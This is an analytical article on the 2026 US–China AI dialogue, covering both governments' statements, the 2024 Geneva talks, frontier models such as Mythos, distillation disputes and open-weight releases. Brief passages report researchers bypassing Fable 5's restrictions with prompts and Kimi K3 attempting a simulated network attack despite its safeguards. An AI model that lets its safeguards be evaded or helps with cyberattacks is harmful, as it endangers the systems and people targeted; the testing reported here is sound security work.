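# What Washington and Beijing each wanted from the 2026 US–China AI dialogue

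## What the two governments announced in May 2026

At their summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open the US–China AI dialogue, a channel for talks between their governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Trump's visit was the first to China by a sitting US president since 2017. The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They first met under the new agreement in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

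From the start, American officials described the talks as a way to keep powerful AI away from hackers and terrorists, while Chinese officials said they were about developing and governing AI. Many observers concluded that little would come of the dialogue. Whether they were right depends partly on what the officials said in May, which was surprisingly little. The Americans made some remarks in interviews, and the Chinese gave two sentences at a press briefing.

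Much of the worry concerned *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. The one that concerned officials in May 2026 was Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Mythos had exposed major security flaws in software, and that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and planned to release it at first only to selected business partners. A developer cannot restrict access in this way to an *open-weight model*, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public and anyone can download, run and alter it. News reports usually call such models "open-source". The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known developer of open-weight models.

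*Non-state actors* are people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal hackers or terrorist organisations. *Export controls* here means the US rules that ban the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China or require a licence for it. These controls matter because training and running frontier models takes very large numbers of chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the rules by approving limited sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, but kept controls on more advanced designs, as Domino Theory explained in *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

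### From a newspaper report to an agreement

*The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report, on 6 May, that the two governments were weighing official discussions of AI and might put the subject on the summit agenda. It cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the story the same day but said it could not immediately verify it. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* lists the three topics that the *Journal*'s sources mentioned: AI models that behave in unexpected ways, autonomous military systems, and misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors. Mitchell (2026) writes in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi* that both sides had recurring conversations in mind.

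Some of these topics are easier than others for two rival governments to discuss. A model that behaves unexpectedly, or in the extreme case escapes the control of the people responsible for it, would most likely come from one of the few laboratories that can build frontier models, most of which are American or Chinese. Autonomous weapons belong to armies, so on either subject each government would have to talk about its own companies or forces. Hackers and terrorists are easier to discuss because neither government has to answer for them. But that topic isn't entirely neutral, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

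The *Journal* named Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as the leader of the American side. Beijing had not yet designated his counterpart, though Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had been involved in discussions on setting up the channel. Finance officials are a slightly odd choice for talks about unintended behaviour by AI models, and they seem to have been chosen for convenience. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the subject. The researchers note that those teams were in frequent and stable contact after many rounds of trade talks. They also expected the arrangement to pull the AI talks towards trade questions, including export controls.

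Before the summit, Chinese officials committed to very little. Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing said only that the two sides were in touch about arrangements for the visit. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, went a little further in an interview, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China took Xie's remarks as a hint that Beijing might accept a wider range of safety topics than Bessent later stressed (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

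Trump and Xi held their main talks on 14 May. In an interview from the sidelines that day with the business channel CNBC, Bessent became the first American official to describe the plan in public. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said. They would set up a "protocol" on best practices, to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) overstates this by describing the two countries as unveiling a protocol. Bessent said that they were going to set one up, and he gave none of its terms.

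He said more about the balance of power. The discussions were possible, he said, because "we are in the lead", and he doubted that they would be happening if China were as far ahead. The United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The Fudan researchers, drawing on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent in March. But a general performance score is a poor guide to skill at cyberattacks, which is what had alarmed people about Mythos.

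Trump was less definite. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails (the officials' loose word for limits on what AI systems do or who can use them), he said that he and Xi had talked about it. He then said that guardrails were hard to arrange between competitors, and a moment later that "we want to have some guardrails". *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, reproduces the exchange and treats it and Bessent's interview as informal confirmation. The White House had made no formal announcement.

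Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May, four days after the summit, when a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV raised the subject at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. The same day, Bessent spoke to Reuters in Paris, where he was attending a meeting of finance ministers. In the interview, which the Miami Herald carried under the title *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce, Bessent says*, he gave the only timetable that anyone offered in May. He said officials would likely begin consulting within four to eight weeks, with the aim of stopping models such as Mythos, or tools from DeepSeek, from spreading to non-state actors.

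### The two statements side by side

In the English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the spokesperson says that the two countries need to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", and that the presidents had "constructive exchanges" and agreed to launch a dialogue. The table compares this short statement with what Bessent said in his two interviews.

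| | Scott Bessent, 14 and 19 May | Guo Jiakun, 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to talk | "The two AI superpowers", with the US in the lead | The governments of "two leading AI powers" |
| In what form | A "protocol" | A "government-to-government dialogue" |
| About what | Guardrails and "best practices for AI" | No agenda; the general task is AI's "development" and "governance" |
| To what end | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | "Social progress and the common welfare of the international community" |
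| When | Probably within four to eight weeks | No date |

Some of the Chinese wording can't support much interpretation, because it is a translation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the state news agency's English version, reports that the presidents agreed to "hold" a dialogue where the ministry's version has "launch", and it uses "progress of human civilization" where the ministry's has "social progress". The pairing of development with governance is more reliable, because it appears in both versions and in a third, from the news agency AFP, which Malay Mail published. All three put development first.

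Guo did not mention non-state actors or use the words "risk" or "safety", although the embassy in Washington had talked about risk less than two weeks earlier. He named no lead official and did not endorse Bessent's timetable. The CCTV reporter had asked about "AI regulation" and an agreement on "dialogue and cooperation", but when Guo described what the presidents had agreed, he mentioned dialogue and not regulation or cooperation, which may be ordinary caution. He did say that the two countries need to work together, but as a general principle rather than something Trump had agreed to.

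Bessent left out just as much. Of the topics in the *Journal*'s report, he mentioned only misuse by non-state actors, not autonomous weapons or models that behave unexpectedly. He did not offer joint work on developing AI, which is half of what Guo described. In the CNBC interview, he also gave China no visible role in writing the rules and said the rest of the world would receive American practices and values. Guo spoke of two leading powers and did not rank them.

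Neither man linked the dialogue to export controls. Chips came up on CNBC because Reuters had just reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Bessent replied that he did not know about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions.

His timetable was wrong. The eight weeks from 19 May ended in mid-July, and later that month Reuters's sources described plans for a first meeting in September, according to Quartz (2026).

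### What the summit documents contain

Both governments published written accounts of the summit, but AI is missing from the main ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, does not mention it. The document leads with two new boards for trade and investment. It also covers Chinese supplies of rare earths, an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and even the renewal of expired listings for more than 400 American beef facilities. Two days later, however, Bessent told Reuters that the summit's most important achievements were the arrangements on trade, investment and AI.

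The fact sheet's omission of the AI talks suggests that AI mattered less to whoever drafted it than to Bessent, though it is weak evidence of Trump's own view. The White House may have left the talks out because they had no terms yet and the sheet mostly lists deals for American workers, farmers and industry. But the sheet also includes a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, which had no terms either.

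China's main summit documents don't mention the dialogue either. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a readout (a government's own summary of a meeting) of the 14 May talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In it, Xi names the economy and trade, health, agriculture, tourism, ties between the two peoples, and law enforcement as areas for more exchange and cooperation, but not AI. The ministry's readout of the next day's meeting at the leadership compound, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), also omits AI. Each government kept the dialogue out of its main summit papers and let an individual official speak about it, so it would be a mistake to see Washington as eager and Beijing as reluctant.

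In the Chinese readout, Xi said that he and Trump had agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that matters for the later talks. He meant a relationship with cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and a lasting peace. The White House accepted a version of the formula but added the condition "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The day before Xi and Trump's talks, scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, had named AI as an area that needed this kind of stability.

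### Three meanings of "priority"

Commentators in May often said that Washington's priority was hackers and Beijing's was development. "Priority" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

What a government wanted can mean its *stated aim*, the purpose that an official gives in public, such as Bessent's remark about non-state actors. Stated aims are easy to find and easy to announce, and officials fit them to their audience. Bessent was talking to American viewers of a business channel, who would presumably have been less receptive to an appeal to the common welfare of the international community.

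It can also mean a *bargaining demand*, something one government wants from the other in return for its agreement. Relief from chip controls is the usual example. Geopolitechs recounts that the Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector at the 2024 talks. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap. He may well be right, but Guo asked for nothing on 19 May, so for that month the demand is McGuire's inference, not a position Beijing had announced.

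Finally, an observer can infer a *preference shown by action* from what a government does, especially when the choice means giving something up. Malay Mail reported, for example, that Beijing had blocked the American company Meta from acquiring an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Beijing therefore probably cares about keeping AI technology at home, however warmly its spokesperson talks about working together.

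Actions also need interpreting, as the H200 approvals show. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" on the same day that the approvals became public. One could conclude that he did not mean it, or that the Commerce Department and the Treasury were pursuing different goals, which would make it risky to infer a single American preference from either. Later in May, researchers at Fudan University interpreted the approvals as a compromise by a government that wanted neither to abandon the Chinese market entirely nor to give China a stable source of advanced computing power.

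## The 2024 Geneva talks and what came of them

Pessimists and optimists about the 2026 dialogue cited the same precedent, a single meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had called for such talks at a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to reduce the risks of advanced systems "through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result, noting that the form and substance of the talks were still unclear and that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one.

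The two foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the talks. American officials then told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks, mainly those of advanced systems, and sought no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). A senior official quoted by Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, said that the talks were not about technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

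Before the talks began, Washington had excluded its export controls on chips, which were the Chinese government's main complaint, and any joint work on developing AI. The Chinese delegation therefore had little to gain from the American agenda apart from the meeting itself.

### Who sat at the table

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

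Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated in full, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Beijing sent officials from Yang's department, which manages relations with the United States. Geopolitechs pointed out soon after the meeting that a different part of the Foreign Ministry, the arms control department, handles international negotiations on AI governance. The Americans had come for a specialist discussion of risk, but Beijing seemed to be treating the meeting as part of its relationship with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks, with AI safety a secondary concern.

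Later writers have put the contrast more sharply. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a similar description and blame the mismatch for the drift into politics and trade. (They also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's readout supports.)

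This contrast is probably too simple. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator all sent representatives, and the two leading Americans were a national security official and a diplomatic envoy. The delegations differed more clearly in who was in charge. China's was led by the department responsible for relations with the United States, which would naturally raise China's largest grievances against that country, and the technical agencies were there in support.

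### The two readouts

The governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own summary the next day. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it in-depth, professional and constructive.

Each summary also contained a complaint. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said that the United States had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China had taken a stern stance on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, uses the translation "repression" instead of "pressure".

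Neither side spelled out its complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not elaborate on the kind of misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it involved surveillance, disinformation and human rights. It may also have included military uses, because the official who briefed Reuters before the meeting had complained that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. China's complaint about "restrictions" presumably covered more than chips, since Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 to limit American investment in China's AI industry.

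The summaries also differed on who should make international rules. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to take the leading role and said China was willing to work towards a global framework and standards. Watson spoke only of building "global consensus" and did not mention the UN. She affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and the Chinese summary ended with a renewed commitment to what the presidents had agreed in California, so both governments left room for another meeting.

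### Sullivan's explanation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has given two accounts of the Geneva talks that differ in emphasis. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He does not name those areas, and he was arguing for new talks at the time.

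Sullivan's other account, given in the *Los Angeles Times* report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), is gloomier. The report appeared in May 2026, just before the Beijing summit. Four people who had attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed. The Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations or restrictions" on a capability as "a trap".

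He gave another reason besides distrust. Chinese leaders, he said, were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning they were less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) was coming and would change everything. Talk of *loss of control* (an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, who cannot readily stop it) therefore seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

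Which explanation is right matters for later talks. If Chinese officials found the risks abstract, a frightening enough model might change their minds. A fear of being trapped would be harder to remove, because stronger evidence of danger would only look like a more persuasive lure. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were ever as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. He notes that the heads of China's leading AI laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. But those complaints came from technologists, and mostly in 2026, so they are weak evidence of what diplomats believed in 2024.

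Nearly all of this comes from Americans. By contrast, the Chinese experts whom Geopolitechs described in 2024 worried mainly about China's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead in regulating it, because Chinese companies had to meet requirements on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation. Congress had passed no comparable law, and the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments by companies. Someone who thought China was ahead could wonder why Washington was asking it for restraint, even without suspecting a trap.

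### The nuclear statement in Peru

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during a Pacific economic summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The two governments returned to the subject of military AI in November 2026. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the Lima meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons.

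The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, and it does not define human control. A president who deliberates for an hour is in control of that decision, but it is much less clear whether a president with four minutes to approve a software-generated recommendation is also in control. The sentence also does not cover AI in the systems that warn of an attack, select targets or carry orders. The *Los Angeles Times* says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control", which overstates the text because that term normally includes many of those systems.

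The leaders also set up no way to check compliance, and their statement came with no timetable or body to continue the work. Sullivan has explained that checking compliance would be hard because missiles and warheads have signatures that an outsider can detect and count, while it is far harder to count algorithms or discover everything that one of them can do. He told reporters at a briefing in Lima that the readout would present the point as an agreement, but the White House used the verb "affirmed".

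MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the US–China announcement on human control of nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. US restraint clearly didn't depend on China's, because the United States had already made such a declaration and had been pressing China and Russia to match it.

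Making the statement publicly had a drawback for China, however. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and Sullivan writes that bilateral talks on the subject would open "daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said that reporters would have to ask Beijing. He did not think there was any imminent risk of someone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. He presented the statement as a place to start.

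Xi objected to the chip controls at the same meeting, and Biden defended them. There is no sign that Xi got any relief from the controls in return for agreeing to the sentence on nuclear weapons. This suggests that Beijing will agree to some things on AI even if Washington doesn't ease the controls, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a more demanding limit.

### Did Geneva lead to Lima?

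The White House's Lima readout describes the leaders' general remarks on AI safety as "building on" the earlier dialogue, and AI Safety in China credits the May 2024 talks with producing a later agreement.

The dates make it hard to believe that the nuclear statement originated in the Geneva talks. Sullivan writes that it took "more than a year of negotiation". The statement came on 16 November 2024, so by his account negotiations began no later than the Woodside summit, six months before the Geneva talks. Martina and Hunnicutt's report also shows that the State Department was already pressing China on the issue before Geneva. When reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would be a priority at the talks, the senior official declined to prejudge the discussion, and neither readout mentions them.

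The Geneva meeting did not begin the negotiation, and there is no public evidence that it settled any of the issues. It may still have helped, for example by letting the Americans make their case to more of the Chinese government. The presidents' meeting probably mattered more, since it gave both sides a deadline and Biden had only two months left in office.

### Two years without talks

No second round followed, although Geopolitechs reported that the two governments had agreed to hold one. The gap began under Biden, who remained in office for eight months after Geneva. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but found their approach "far more laissez-faire" and thought they "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs also describes the Trump administration as lukewarm, and says the two governments' dealings over AI in this period centred on chips and computing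 power.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") shortly before the talks resumed in September 2026. Xiao (2026) said that the two leading AI powers had held no formal dialogue on the technology for two years, while accidents involving frontier systems were becoming more common.

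Pessimists expect a repeat of Geneva, with Washington raising safety, Beijing answering with export controls, and the meeting producing nothing. That fairly describes the 2024 talks, but the prediction rests on one meeting that was never followed by another. Optimists point to the nuclear statement in Lima, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could do something together on AI. But it took a year of work for them to endorse one sentence that Washington had already adopted as its own policy.

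Singer accepts that Geneva failed but doubts that it is a good guide to 2026, because more people in China now take extreme risks seriously. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that has built its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from Geneva that both governments should send senior officials together with technical experts and keep export controls out of the talks. The Americans tried to exclude export controls in 2024 by announcing in advance that they were not negotiable, but the Chinese delegation raised them anyway.

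## What Washington wanted: powerful models kept from hackers and terrorists

In Geneva, the American delegation wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced AI in general. Two years later, Bessent gave the new talks the narrower purpose of keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. By then, American officials had a specific worry, Mythos.

### Mythos and the banks

A model that quickly finds flaws in widely used software can help both the maintainers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic tried to give maintainers a head start by limiting its Mythos model to about 40 technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, RTÉ reported. Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Keegan in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. Singer adds that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found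 some that experts missed for decades.

In April 2026 the Treasury invited the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting in Washington to warn them. The chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were among those who came. Bessent told CNBC (2026) that by mid-May his department had been working with the 11 largest banks and was moving on to the bigger regional ones. It planned to share what it learned with small community banks.

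Lawder reported that officials feared criminal or terrorist organisations would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. That fear is a better reason than convenience for having a Treasury secretary lead talks on AI.

Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. If he was right, Anthropic's caution could protect the banks only until someone less cautious, quite possibly in China, had a comparable model. That risk is probably the best argument for discussing the subject with Beijing at all.

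The worry about hackers was better supported than the worry about terrorists. Bessent did not mention terrorists on CNBC, or explain what a terrorist group might do with Mythos that a criminal gang would not.

### Safety without slowing down

In the same interview, Bessent said the government's job was to get "the most innovation and the highest level of safety". He did not want to "stifle innovation", and he stressed that everything the AI companies had done so far was voluntary. He did not say which goal should take priority if the two conflicted.

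Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. By that logic, Washington has to protect its lead to have safety talks, and almost any measure against Chinese AI counts as a safety measure. He may only have been reassuring an American audience, but a Chinese official who read the transcript could reasonably conclude that he saw safety and American primacy as the same goal.

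Trump said less about the purpose. When a reporter on Air Force One asked him on 15 May what kind of guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", though no standard set exists. The reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump said "Could be", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He did not bring up non-state actors. Before the trip, his officials told reporters that they would raise concerns about AI but did not say which ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In May, then, the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors was Bessent's, and it is hard to tell how far Trump shared it.

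Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), was more open about the conflict. He told reporters in Singapore on 30 May, after a regional security conference, that he wanted guardrails but also wanted to "maintain an advantage", which he called a "competing tension" (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). He said guardrail conversations were productive, "but it's also our job to run the fastest". By his account, the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together, a much weaker commitment than the protocol Bessent had promised two weeks earlier.

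### Four kinds of control

"Making sure non-state actors don't get hold of these models" could mean several different policies:

- **Preventing theft.** A government or company stops outsiders from taking a model's weights (its trained parameters) from the developer's computers.
- **Limiting access.** The model stays on the developer's servers, and only approved people may use it.
- **Limiting open release.** Developers may not publish the weights of certain models.
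- **Limiting what is built.** Developers may not train certain models in the first place.

Washington rejected limits on building AI models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly states that it does not require a license to develop or publish models. Under the order, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are to design classified tests that identify models with advanced hacking skills. The government then invites, but does not require, the developers of those models to give it access for up to 30 days before release, according to Greenberg Traurig.

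Limits on access fell mainly on American companies and soon stopped being voluntary. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a restricted version, to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign nationals. The company shut down both models for all customers to ensure it complied. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

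The administration's position on open release was less clear. On 19 May Bessent had named DeepSeek's tools, alongside Mythos, as things to keep from non-state actors. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the next one can be kept from criminals only if DeepSeek doesn't publish it. Two months later, MeriTalk reported, Bessent told Fox Business that "this administration supports open-source models". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing new models includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after release. Bessent's publicly stated aim for China would therefore require a rule that his own government had refused to write. The administration had, however, considered restricting American dealings with Chinese laboratories because of the risks of open models.

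Theft was the one subject on which Washington made a formal complaint to Beijing, though the complaint did not concern stolen weights.

### The charge of "industrial-scale" theft

On 23 April, three weeks before the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by *distillation*. To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. The developer doesn't need to see the original model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Kratsios objected to doing it secretly to a competitor's. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies,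 DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The charge has some connection to hackers and terrorists. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International. A copy might keep much of the original's skill at finding flaws while no longer refusing to help criminals, who could get it if the copier published the weights. But Kratsios also complained that copied models could be sold as near equals at a fraction of the cost, a commercial objection that would apply even if every Chinese model were safe.

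Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson who announced the AI dialogue less than a month later, called it groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. He urged Washington to stop suppressing Chinese technology and do more to promote scientific exchange. The embassy in Washington said that China attached great importance to intellectual property. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes both replies, and neither addresses the alleged fake accounts. Fudan University's researchers described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation.

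The public evidence supports a narrower claim than Kratsios made. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for punishing the Chinese laboratories but concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any one laboratory's work. The debate had relied on disclosures by the American companies that were the alleged victims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

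The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about the matter on 24 April, according to Just Security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow, but not require, the president to sanction them.

The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model, and said it would publish the weights. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials were careful to defend legitimate distillation and open models in general. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese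 models had been distilled from his company's.

By the summer, then, Washington's most specific demand of China concerned copying by Chinese companies. Hackers and terrorists hardly came into it.

### Three cases

Three situations, all of them real or close to it, show how much Bessent's stated aim covers.

**A Chinese company publishes an open-weight model that is good at finding flaws.** This came close to happening on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored lower than both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model first.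 It admitted that once the weights were public, it could not control how people altered or used them.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai had thus adopted a short version of Anthropic's practice with Mythos before the two governments had held a single meeting, which makes a request for staged release look less hopeless than the pessimists supposed. But Z.ai did eventually publish *GLM-5.3*, and two weeks is not long for the maintainers of hundreds of software projects to fix the flaws the model can find.

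American policy could do little to keep Chinese models from hackers and terrorists. The White House framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have less reason to seek. Sanctions might discourage the next release, but they cannot stop people from using model files they have already downloaded.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) offers evidence on how much danger such a release adds. It reports a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. On 41 tasks built around real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on about 20. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3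 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary criminal customer would have got less out of them than these scores suggest.

That gap may not last. Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was roughly as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos. If they do, keeping a model like Mythos private would give defenders a useful lead of some months, but it would not keep the capability from non-state actors permanently.

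When criminals rent access to an American model, the developer keeps the weights, so it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Washington can deal with most of this misuse without China. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing criminal law, including against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

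But safeguards can fail. The June order against Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon's researchers had got round some of the model's restrictions with particular prompts. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said competing models might share it. If the worry was criminals, banning foreigners was a strange remedy, since it would have cut off a hospital in France but not a criminal in America. Customer checks are unreliable too. If companies could run thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, a well-organised criminal group could presumably run a few.

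At a conference in Singapore in April, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access to Mythos, and the company declined. *The New York Times* reported the request in May. According to Keegan's summary, officials in Washington saw it as a possible attempt to get the model for the Chinese government.

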